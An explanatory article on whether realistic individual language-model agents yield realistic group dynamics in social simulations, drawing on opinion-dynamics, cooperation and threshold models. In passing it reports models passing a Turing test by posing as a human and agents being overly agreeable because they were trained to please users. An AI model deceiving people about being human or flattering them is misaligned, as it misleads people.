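# Why realistic individual agents do not guarantee realistic groups in language model simulations

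## What simulated groups of language models are and how their realism is tested

Social simulation uses computer models to study how the actions of many individuals add up to the behaviour of a group. In older models, a simulated person is little more than a number and a rule. The DeGroot model, from 1974, represents each person's opinion as a number and at every step changes it to an average of the neighbours' opinions, until everyone agrees. Since about 2023, many researchers have replaced the rule with a language model, which is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The simulated people now argue in sentences, and researchers do not have to specify in advance how they change their minds.

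Each member of a simulated group is a language model agent, which is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with a role, a memory and a set of possible actions. The role is usually a persona, a description of a person (age, job, opinions, sometimes a life story) for the agent to play. The language model that an agent runs on is called its base model. Often one base model runs the whole group, so a nurse, an accountant and a retiree may be the same model given three different prompts.

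The field has grown quickly. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, searched the Scopus database in August 2026 and found 1,266 records from 2023 onwards that mention language models or generative agents together with social simulation or agent-based modelling. After screening these and some preprints, they kept 74 studies in which language models drove interacting agents. The groups range from 25 "generative agents" in a simulated small town to more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, list their uses as explaining cooperation and the spread of opinion, trying out content moderation and platform designs, and increasingly informing decisions in policy and public health. Unrealistic groups do the most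 damage when they inform such decisions.

### One round of a simulation

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) includes its basic prompts word for word, so its simulation is a good one to follow step by step. For ten rounds, twenty-five agents discuss one contested question, such as whether government should put environmental goals or economic growth first.

For example, one agent plays a shop owner who has local households and businesses in mind. Its prompt begins with a standing instruction that gives it this role and an initial belief, such as "moderately against." The agent is told that it may keep or change this belief after hearing the others, and that it should give its honest belief each round. Thirteen of the 25 agents also get a sentence telling them that, like humans, they have confirmation bias and will more readily believe whatever supports their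 view.

In round one, the prompt adds the question and an instruction to write an opening statement worded as strongly as the assigned belief. The model returns a stance label (one of seven, from "strongly against" to "strongly for"), a confidence between 0 and 100, and two or three sentences of reasoning. The program records the label and the confidence but passes only the reasoning to other agents.

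For round two, the program assembles a new prompt for each agent. The shop owner's prompt contains the standing instruction again, the question, and the shop owner's own reasoning from round one. It then lists the reasoning of every agent linked to the shop owner, one line each, under identifiers that don't reveal their jobs or stances. This adds 24 other texts in a fully connected group and an average of six or seven in the two sparser networks that Fadel and colleagues tried. The prompt ends with a request for the agent's honest belief now. The program then puts the reasoning from all 25 replies into the prompts for round three.

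The model retains nothing between rounds. In round five, it generates the shop owner's opinions only from the persona and the sentences in that round's prompt. Because a reply can go into as many as 24 other prompts, a habit of the base model, such as balanced phrasing, can appear throughout what the group reads in the next round.

Other simulations give each agent more information. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built each agent as a "digital twin" of a real participant in a discussion experiment. The prompt includes that person's age, education, politics, religion and occupation, their starting opinion and their reason for it, and the posts and chat messages they have seen so far. In long simulations, the history becomes too long for the prompt, so many systems store it externally and retrieve only the entries that score high on relevance, recency or importance, as Taillandier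 and colleagues describe.

Fadel and colleagues used a second language model to turn the texts into numbers. It read each text without any information about its writer and placed it on the seven-step scale. As a check, one member of the team labelled 1,473 texts by hand. The model's label matched the hand label in 61.8 per cent of them and was at most one step away in 92.5 per cent. This is accurate enough to detect a group moving along the scale, though it leaves some noise in any single figure.

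### Tests of one agent

Single-agent realism is how closely one agent, tested by itself, matches a person or a kind of person. Li and Tao (2026) describe the usual tests in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. People or other models rate how well an agent keeps to its persona, often after an interview. Researchers also give agents psychological tests and multiple-choice questionnaires, or put them into an interactive task, such as a game with explicit rules, and look at the outcome.

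The best-known conversational test is the Turing test, which language models now pass. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. A program indistinguishable from a person would be picked half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked 73 per cent of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent. In fifteen-minute games, the newer GPT-5 was picked 59 per cent of the time. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to be harder to fool, because models see much less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal language. But only 17 of the 36 final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2 were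 right, while 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

GPT-4.5's score depended on a persona, though. It won 73 per cent of its games when the prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but 36 per cent when the prompt told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human. Every game behind the higher figure therefore featured much the same character. A hundred copies of this witness might each fool a judge, but as a group they would be far more alike than a hundred people. Jones and Bergen read the score as a measure of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which interrogators based mostly on small talk and style. The procedure doesn't measure whether many such witnesses differ from one another as people do.

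Researchers can also repeat a human experiment with agents as the participants and compare the results. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the main effect sizes among agents correlated at 0.915 with those in human experiments, but the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's did. An effect size typically compares averages, so agents can reproduce it even when they all answer nearly alike.

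### Tests of a group

Group realism is how closely the course and outcome of interaction among agents match those of comparable human groups. Some games can be used to test either individual or group realism. Ye and colleagues used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate and each gains by betraying a partner who does. They ran it with an agent facing a fixed strategy and with two agents facing each other. The first setup tests only the agent's own choices. In the second, each agent responds to the other's moves, so the behavior to be explained is that of the pair.

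With larger groups, researchers look at several outcomes:

- **Final agreement.** Did everyone end on the same side, and on which one? Fadel and colleagues counted the runs in which one side of the question had no supporters left after ten rounds.
- **Spread of opinion.** How far apart are the members at the end, compared with the start or with a run in which they never talked? *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) applies the comparison with and without discussion to recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the effect of discussion differs from model to model.
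- **Cooperation over time.** *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) follows agents through a repeated dilemma on a network and charts how likely they are to cooperate, given the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the round before.
- **Network shape.** Where agents choose their own contacts, do the links fall as they do among people? According to *Simulating hashtag dynamics with networked groups of generative agents* (2025), networks of communicating models have shown preferential attachment, the tendency of members with many links to attract still more.

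In the cooperation study, the simulated groups could reproduce how cooperation changed over time in human groups without reproducing the mix of individuals. People differed widely in how ready they were to cooperate, while the simulated populations often had a narrower or differently shaped range. A realistic group result therefore does not guarantee realistic individuals either.

All of these measures need a baseline. Chuang and colleagues had 697 groups of four people discuss 107 contested topics, so they can compare each real group with a simulated one that has the same four personas and opening opinions. They run the agents in two ways. In "next message prediction", an agent receives the real human conversation so far and writes one more message. In "full dynamics simulation", the agents' own messages accumulate in the prompts, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. The second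 is the actual test of a group, while the first is closer to a test of one agent because the human messages keep bringing the conversation back on track.

Many simulations have no such human record to compare against. Li and Tao note that evaluators of simulated towns often ask only whether the society looks human-like. This applies the Turing test's question to a group.

### How to measure a loss of variety

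Stance variance is the spread of the members' positions on a question. Fadel and colleagues code positions from −1 (strongly against) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly for). Take the group's average, find each member's distance from it, square the distances and average the squares:

variance = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where N is the number of members, xᵢ the position of member i and x̄ the average position. On this scale the variance is 0 when all members hold the same position and 1 when two equal camps stand at the opposite ends.

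Suppose five agents start evenly spread at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. Their average is 0, and the squared distances from it are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which have a mean of 0.5. The table gives three ways their discussion might end.

| | Positions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5, +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After: drift to the middle | −0.5, 0, 0, 0, +0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
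| After: two camps | −1, −1, 0, +1, +1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| After: everyone on one side | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0 |

In the first of these endings, the group's average is unchanged but its variance has fallen by four fifths. The two agents with strong views no longer hold them, so if the simulation was meant to find out how many people would fight a new policy, it can no longer do so. The average doesn't show this loss, and it is also the same for the group that splits into camps. Variance alone isn't enough either, because it is zero whether all five agents are at 0 or all five are at +1, so it makes sense to read the two numbers together.

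Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring the loss with an index, 1 minus the final variance divided by the initial variance. The index is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8 for the drift to the middle and −0.6 for the two camps, negative because the spread grew. Homogenisation is the general name for such a loss, whether in what members say, believe or do.

People who talk to each other also move closer together, so a fall in variance is not unrealistic in itself. The complaint against simulated groups is that they over-converge, meaning they agree more often, faster or more completely than comparable human groups, which only human data can establish. A fall in variance may also have causes other than the conversation. A base model that rewrites its own earlier text ten times may drift from its assigned position without seeing any other agent's text. Fadel and colleagues therefore pair every group run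 with a solo reference, in which the same agents go through the same rounds but the program leaves the neighbours' texts out of the prompts.

### From the individual to the group

Most simulations assume, usually without saying so, that if the individual agents pass the first kind of test, the group will pass the second. Li and Tao describe this as an implicit premise that connecting sufficiently human-like agents will produce realistic collective behaviour. Chuang and colleagues explicitly reject it, writing that "single-agent authenticity does not guarantee realistic emergent dynamics".

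The example of the five agents above suggests why the premise is hard to check one agent at a time. After the agents drift to the middle, three of them hold a neutral view. Any one of the three could defend that view to any judge for fifteen minutes in perfectly human prose. The problem, if any, shows only when someone compares the five replies as a group with what five real people would have said.

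Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is and what causes it. Some think that agents built from rich material about real people, such as long interviews, already resemble those people closely enough for simulated groups to provide evidence on at least some questions. Others argue that matching each individual cannot guarantee a realistic group, even in principle, because the group's behaviour also depends on how its members respond to one another. Some attribute the problem to persona collapse, in which agents with different personas but the same base model respond too much alike even before they interact. Still others think that many group results come from the experiment's design, specifically the wording of the prompts, the order of turns and the choice of who reads whose messages.

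## The case for trusting simulated groups

The most direct argument for trusting a simulated group is that realistic agents make a realistic group. Societies consist of individuals, so making the agents more realistic should make the group more realistic. The modeller also no longer has to write rules for how news spreads or friendships form, because these can emerge from what the agents do and say to each other.

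### Better individuals

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) tried this with 25 agents in a simulated small town called Smallville. Each agent ran on ChatGPT and started with one paragraph about its job and relationships. The program retrieved stored memories for each prompt, and also had the model draw broader conclusions from them and plan each day in advance.

The team first tested the agents individually by interviewing them. A hundred people ranked how believable the answers were, alongside answers from agents with parts of the memory system switched off and answers that online workers had written in character. The agents with the full memory system ranked first, ahead of the human writers.

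Then the town ran for two simulated days. At the start, only one agent, Isabella, knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and 5 of the 12 she had invited came to the café. The share of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. In a conventional game, a designer would have had to script these interactions.

But there was no human town to compare it with, so we can't tell whether 13 of 25 neighbours hearing about the party is too many or too few. Park and colleagues also noticed that the agents were too cooperative. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, although these ideas didn't suit her character. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. The team suspected that the agents were too cooperative because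 the underlying model had been trained to be helpful to users.

Believability is still the usual standard. A review cited in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) found that 22 of 35 papers on language model simulations used it as their main form of validation. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) set a much stricter standard, which is whether the agent gives the same answer as one particular person.

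An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. Each person's full transcript, averaging about 6,500 words, went into the prompt of the agent that played them. The people and agents then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five psychology experiments.

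People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants did everything except the interview again two weeks later. On the survey they repeated their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time, while the agents matched them 68.85 per cent of the time. The headline score divides one by the other:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

A score of 1 would mean that the agent predicts a person as well as that person's own earlier answers do. The score of 0.85 is higher than the share of answers that the agents got right, which was closer to two thirds. Random guessing would get 27 per cent right. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, so the interviews helped.

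Park and colleagues divided correlations in the same way for personality and got 0.80. The figure fell to 0.66 for economic games, in which players share out money, trust each other with it or pay into a common pot. Agents given the interviews came no closer to people's choices in these games than agents given only demographic facts. This is probably the study's most worrying result for simulated groups, because in most of the games a player's earnings depend on what somebody else does.

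The problem remained when the team reran the agents on a better model, Claude Opus 5.5, for a 2026 revision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based agents' choices in the games were off by 0.28 on average. When people repeated the games after two weeks, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Predicting the average choice for everybody would also be off by 0.28. The agents played too much like people who only want to maximise their earnings.

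On the survey, richer prompts restored some of the variety among people. The standard deviation of the agents' answers was 70 per cent of the participants' when the prompts contained only demographic facts, and 87 per cent when they contained the interview and the person's other survey answers. This supports the idea that more accurate agents make a more accurate population, though Park and colleagues warn that accuracy for individuals doesn't guarantee it.

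### Larger groups and better models

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a social media platform, such as X or Reddit, with up to a million agents who post, comment, follow and vote. A recommendation system selects what each agent sees, and a timetable sets when the agent is online. Yang and colleagues argue that scale matters in itself, since some group behaviour appears only in large groups.

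Unlike Smallville, OASIS can be compared with human records. The team took 198 posts whose spread on Twitter had been recorded, built agents from the profiles and earlier posts of the 100 to 700 users involved in each, and released the posts in the simulation. The number of users reached followed the real pattern with an error of about 30 per cent, but the chains of reposting were shorter than the real ones. The team blames its simplified recommendation system and thin user profiles.

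They also repeated a well-known experiment on herding, the tendency to follow the crowd. Researchers give each new comment one arbitrary like, one arbitrary dislike or neither, then compare the later votes. Agents and people gave similar scores after an initial like, but after an initial dislike, people tended to push the score back up, while agents added further dislikes or held back their likes. Someone who used these agents to test a dislike button would therefore overestimate the harm it does. The agents all ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so newer agents may well behave differently.

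In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can overcome faults like these. They concede that models can stereotype people, try too hard to please, reach humanlike answers through processes unlike human ones, and go wrong in unfamiliar situations. They also concede that models' answers can vary less than people's. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely around a median of 17, while models nearly always pick 19 or 20.

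Anthis and colleagues call all of these problems tractable, partly because most studies have used only a few of the available remedies. Developers train commercial models to be agreeable assistants, but researchers can retrain a model on the results of human experiments. They can also give the model much more information about each person, or ask it to predict people's answers as an expert would, rather than role-play those people.

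Models have also improved quickly. Anthis and colleagues describe a test in which models predicted how much treatments such as persuasive messages changed people's answers in 70 survey experiments. On a measure of correlation with the true effects, two versions of GPT-3 scored −9 and 25 per cent, GPT-3.5 scored 82 per cent and GPT-4 scored 91 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for laypeople.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-wrote this paper and both of Park's studies. He and Park have since co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

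### Errors that cancel

A simulated group could also be accurate even if its members are not. Suppose each agent cooperates more or less often than the person it stands for. If these errors are independent and have a mean of zero, they mostly cancel in the average. The typical error of the average is then σ/√N, where σ is the typical error of one agent and N is the number of agents. With 625 agents that are each typically off by 0.17, it is 0.17/25, or about 0.007. Someone who needs only the average could then tolerate quite unrealistic individuals.

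*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tests this against a large human experiment. Players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours at once. Two cooperators earn 7 each. A defector earns 10 against a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors also get nothing. One network is a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other has 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The prompts called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

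The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the grid. Cooperation levels differed markedly between models. Llama 4 came closest to the human data, so the researchers used it for nearly everything that followed. Its agents reproduced the main features of the human experiment: cooperation fell in the early rounds, then settled at a similar level on both networks.

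The table shows the mean and standard deviation, across players, of the share of rounds in which each player cooperated. In the "reshuffled" versions, players got new neighbours every round.

| | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 | 0.170 | 0.291 | 0.069 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 0.292 | 0.209 | 0.238 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.158 | 0.314 | 0.148 |
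| Uneven network, reshuffled | 0.322 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.089 |

On the grid, the agents' average is 0.077 too low, about eleven times the 0.007 expected if their errors were independent. The comparison is rough because players who react to each other aren't independent, but it suggests that the agents' errors ran mostly in the same direction, and adding more agents doesn't remove a shared error.

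The spread is too narrow in all four versions, most of all where neighbours changed every round. Even on the uneven network, where the spread looks about right, the mix of individuals was off. The researchers compared the agents with an imaginary population in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability, the human average. For each population, they ranked its members and the human players from least to most cooperative, then averaged the gaps between the two rankings. The average gap was 0.074 for the imaginary population and 0.091 for the agents, so the imaginary population was closer to the human mix.

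The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. Among people, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line differed depending on whether the player had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The agents' responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. On the grid, the slope for agents who had just defected had the opposite sign.

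### Choosing the best fit

The match between the curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose Llama 4 for being the closest of the nine models tested. Suppose each model had a 10 per cent chance of landing this close to the human curve by luck. If the models were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent. They aren't independent, since five are versions of Llama, and nobody knows the true chance. But a good fit by the best model is weaker evidence when a team has tried more models.

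A fairer test uses data that was not used to choose the model. The team then tested the model on the uneven network, where it fit about as well. But people had cooperated at similar levels on both networks, so a model chosen for the grid was already more likely to fit the uneven network.

A team can vary more than the model. In this study, the researchers told agents in the prompt that their neighbours were human, and they note that this changed the results substantially. Ye and colleagues warn that repeated interaction can turn small choices like this into large differences between groups. If a team adjusts such details until the curve fits, the fit is only weak evidence that the agents are realistic.

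The researchers then replaced some of the agents with players who chose at random, because some of the human participants may have played without a stable strategy. With 20 per cent random players on the grid, the correlation between round-to-round changes in simulated and human cooperation rose from 0.28 to 0.47, but the typical gap between the two curves grew slightly, from 0.098 to 0.109. The agents' decision rules moved closer to the human ones but still didn't match them.

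The gap was smallest, at 0.049, when 60 per cent of the players chose at random, probably because random players cooperate half the time, which raises an average cooperation rate that was too low. This mixture would be a strange model of people, and the researchers don't propose it as one, but it halves the error of the pure language model population. A close fit to the group's curve is therefore weak evidence that the individuals are realistic.

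Errors may also build up, because each agent reacts to what the others have done. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines models that have humanlike knowledge of social life but fail to reproduce the results of group experiments. It traces the failure to mismatches in individual decisions and in interaction that accumulate from one stage to the next.

### Forecasts and interventions

How much these problems matter depends on how the simulation is used. For forecasting a total under conditions close to those of the human experiment, a matching curve is relevant evidence, even when the individuals are wrong. The cooperation study accepts this use, but not treating the match as grounds for explaining behaviour or designing interventions.

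For example, suppose an organiser wants to pay a tenth of the players on the grid to cooperate in every round. Whether this is worth the money depends on how their neighbours respond. For players who have just defected, the simulated response to more cooperative neighbours goes in the wrong direction, so the simulation could easily predict the effect of the payments wrongly, even if its curve without them matched the human one perfectly. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* makes the same distinction between prediction, for which reproducing an outcome can be enough, and exploring situations that haven't occurred, which requires plausible mechanisms.

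The defenders have good evidence on one type of intervention, in which each participant reads some material and answers alone. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In an earlier version of the study (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. These results support using a model to choose between two vaccination messages, but they don't cover what happens once people argue about the message with their neighbours.

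For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies, which help researchers plan a study with real people, and for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They leave complete studies, such as tests of large policy changes, for later. They also suggest checking parts of a simulated society against human experiments, but these checks still rely on the parts working together as they do among people.

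In the 2026 revision of the interview study, Park and colleagues found that agents with the richest prompts reproduced the ranking of effects across five experiments well, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. Even a researcher who used these simulations only as a pilot study would recruit too few people, because larger effects can be detected with smaller samples.

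### Whether realism makes a model less useful

There is also an objection that would apply if every agent were perfectly realistic. Models are useful partly because they leave things out, and agents that talk like people put many of those things back in. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, show this with a thought experiment about the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how new products spread. The share of the population that adopts a product in one period is

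f(t) = [p + q × F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

where F(t) is the share that has adopted it already, p is the influence of advertising and other outside sources, and q is the influence of earlier adopters. Take p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and a year in which 30 per cent of people own the product. Then (0.01 + 0.045) × 0.7, or about 3.9 per cent of the population, will buy it next. If q doubles, this rises to 7 per cent, and it's obvious why.

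Suppose someone rebuilds the Bass model with 100 language model agents, including Novy, who loves new technology, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. A step in the Bass model often stands for a year, but a conversation takes minutes. The modeller must either let one chat between Novy and Stony represent a year of influence or generate a year's worth of chats. The two may never mention the product unprompted, so the modeller tells them to discuss it and ends the conversation after ten turns.

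The modeller also has to choose how Stony decides whether to buy. A simple rule, such as buying after six advertisements, would make the conversations pointless. Without such a rule, the decision depends entirely on Stony's character, which must be stable enough to withstand one friendly remark but flexible enough to change over the years. The simulation produces an adoption curve and an enormous amount of text. If the curve rises too quickly, the modeller has no parameter q to lower, so they rewrite some prompts and try again.

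Zeng and colleagues conclude that language model agents are weak tools for explaining how individual behaviour produces group patterns. They think such agents are better suited to settings where the conversation itself is of interest, such as mock trials or training for doctors.

They only imagined their simulation, though, and teams that built real ones did find things to adjust. When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendation system from OASIS, posts no longer spread widely, and when they replaced users' real daily rhythms with constant activity, the spread became less realistic. These experiments can show which parts of a simulation matter. They don't let researchers set how strongly one agent influences another, as q does, but researchers can at least measure that influence afterwards and compare it with the human data, as the cooperation study did.

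## Why matching each individual leaves the group's behaviour open

Even if each agent responds almost exactly like the person it plays, a group of these agents could still behave very differently from the group of people. Sociologists worked out why long before language models existed. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a classic example.

### A riot of a hundred and a riot of one

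In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person is deciding whether to riot. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police can't arrest everyone. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. Each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, and the person with a threshold of 0 will start rioting alone.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which makes two rioters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

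If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the same window still breaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Suppose the second crowd is a simulation of the first. Researchers ask each of the 100 agents whether it would join if 0 others were rioting, if 1 other was, and so on up to 99. The agents' answers match the people's on 9,999 of these 10,000 questions. The only difference is that one agent would not join a single rioter, but the person it simulates would. Nobody else in the simulation would join at that point either, so the riot stops at 1 person instead of growing to 100, despite 99.99 per cent accuracy on the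 individual test.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter used this rule to study crowds whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just over, nearly all of them do.

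Agents with the right average threshold can therefore still produce the wrong riot if they are slightly too alike. Suppose the standard deviation of thresholds is 13 among the people and 11.3 among the agents. The agents then have 87 per cent of the people's spread. In Park and colleagues' interview study, the agents with the richest prompts kept that share of the spread in survey answers. Under the rule, about two agents join the riot, when nearly all of them should.

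The group's behaviour also depends on who pays attention to whom. Suppose 48 people in a crowd are rioting and 52 are not. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. With friends counted twice, the rioters' share is 63/120, or 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. When Granovetter's team added friendships like these to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was one rioter instead of 100.

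Chance alone can decide the outcome. If crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 per cent have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore end with at most one rioter. A perfect simulation of this city would often produce a different outcome from any single human crowd, so researchers would need to compare many crowds to see that it was right.

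### Answers that depend on each other

Dependence between people matters even in a single vote. Take 25 agents who each say yes with probability one half, and count yes as 1 and no as 0. The variance of one agent's answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the share of yes answers in the whole group, we also need the covariance c, which measures how far two agents' answers vary together:

variance of the share = (25 × 0.25 + 25 × 24 × c) / 25²

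The first term adds up the 25 agents' variances. The second adds up the covariance of each agent with each of the other 24.

If the answers are independent, c is 0, so the variance is 6.25/625 = 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.10. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.2, c is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the variance rises to (6.25 + 30)/625 = 0.058 and the standard deviation to about 0.24.

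So a fairly weak correlation makes the group's result more than twice as variable, even though each agent still says yes half the time. If the agents answer independently, at least 20 of the 25 give the same answer in 0.4 per cent of groups. If their answers are correlated, the percentage depends on what produces the correlation. In one simple model, each group draws its own probability of yes from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which is smooth and centred on one half, and its agents then answer independently with that probability. This gives a correlation of 0.2, and at least 20 agents give the same answer in 29 per cent of groups.

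A larger group doesn't solve this. With 2,500 agents, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 if the answers are independent, but only to 0.22 if they are correlated at 0.2.

Simulated answers can become correlated because the agents all read the same early message, or because they share a base model and some detail of the prompt pushes them all in the same direction. People's answers are correlated too, for their own reasons. A realistic group's answers need to be about as correlated as a human group's, and researchers can't measure that correlation from how often each agent says yes.

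### Coleman's boat

Sociologists often use a diagram called Coleman's boat to think about the step from individuals to groups. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), James Coleman used it to break down Max Weber's argument that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. The argument starts with a fact about society (Protestant doctrine), goes down to individuals' values, across to their economic behaviour, and back up to another fact about society (a capitalist economy). Drawn as arrows, these steps look roughly like the hull of a boat.

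Coleman objected to the last arrow. Even if Protestants valued hard work and worked harder because of it, this doesn't explain how their work produced a capitalist economy. Some people have to found companies and others have to take jobs in them, and these positions have to fit together. Coleman found that Weber said almost nothing about how this happened. He made the same complaint about theories in which frustrated individuals become aggressive and a revolution follows, since a revolution also takes organisation.

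He compared the problem to a simulation game, such as the board game Diplomacy, in which each player runs a European power. The players have goals and choose their moves. The rules determine which moves they may make and how each move affects the other players. In a simulation with language models, the model supplies the players and the researchers' program supplies the rules, including who reads whose messages. Making the players more realistic therefore determines only part of how the group behaves.

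Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, points out that Coleman's original diagram seems to show a process that happens only once, and adds an arrow from people's actions back to their beliefs and opportunities. For example, when a magazine began ranking American law schools, applicants used the ranking to choose a school. This forced deans to care about it, and employers started using it to judge graduates, which gave applicants more reason to consult it. A simulated agent that chooses a law school exactly as an applicant would have in the first year of the ranking could still be a poor guide to what happens in the tenth year.

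### The same probabilities with opposite effects

*Bias Cascade* (November 2026) turns the last two stages of Coleman's boat into propositions about language models. It assumes for the sake of argument that models understand social situations about as well as people do, and examines what could still go wrong.

Agents with the same beliefs as people may act differently. Suppose people cooperate if and only if they believe that cooperation pays, and a new policy raises the share who believe this from 1/4 to 3/4. The share who cooperate then also rises from 1/4 to 3/4. Agents could hold the same beliefs but always cooperate, perhaps because their developers trained them to be helpful, so the policy would have no effect on their cooperation.

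The other proposition is that agents may produce a different group result even if, at every moment, they take each action with the same probability as people do. The proof uses an example with two players and two rounds. In round one, both players choose 0 or 1 at random. In round two, player 1 repeats their first choice, and the pair succeeds if player 2 chooses the same number. The proof compares pairs in which player 2 learns player 1's first choice with pairs in which player 2 doesn't.

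Without the information, player 2 also repeats the earlier choice. With it, a human player 2 copies player 1, while a language model in the same seat picks the opposite. All four possible starts are equally likely:

| Round one (player 1, player 2) | Round two, no information | Round two, informed person | Round two, informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0: success | 0, 0: success | 0, 1: failure |
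| 0, 1 | 0, 1: failure | 0, 0: success | 0, 1: failure |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0: failure | 1, 1: success | 1, 0: failure |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1: success | 1, 1: success | 1, 0: failure |

In every column, each player chooses 1 exactly half the time. But the information raises the success rate from 1/2 to 1 among people and lowers it from 1/2 to 0 among the models. Someone who used the simulation to decide whether to share the information would make the wrong decision.

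A researcher could still discover the problem with a single agent by telling it what player 1 chose and seeing what it does. The proof applies only to tests that record how often an agent takes each action but not what it was responding to.

### Thirty experiments

To see whether this happens in practice, the same team built REFLEX, a set of 30 simulated experiments based on classic human studies. Each changes one social factor, such as whether players can punish each other, and measures a group outcome. Most involve 4 to 16 agents.

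The team used each model in two ways. In "knowledge judgment", the model reads a description of the experiment and predicts the direction of the effect. In "effect simulation", the model plays the participants, seeing only what they would see, and the team computes the effect from their behaviour. The score is the share of runs whose effect has the same direction as in the human study minus the share whose effect has the opposite direction. It runs from −1 to 1, and a coin flip would average 0.

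GLM-5.3 did best of the eight models on both tasks. The team also asked it to write simple behavioural rules for the participants, then ran the experiments with these rules instead of language models. The table shows how many of the 30 experiments had each outcome, averaged over five runs.

| Use of GLM-5.3 | Same direction | No effect | Opposite direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | 27.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.847 |
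| Playing the participants | 19.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.453 |
| Writing rules for the participants | 27.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.853 |

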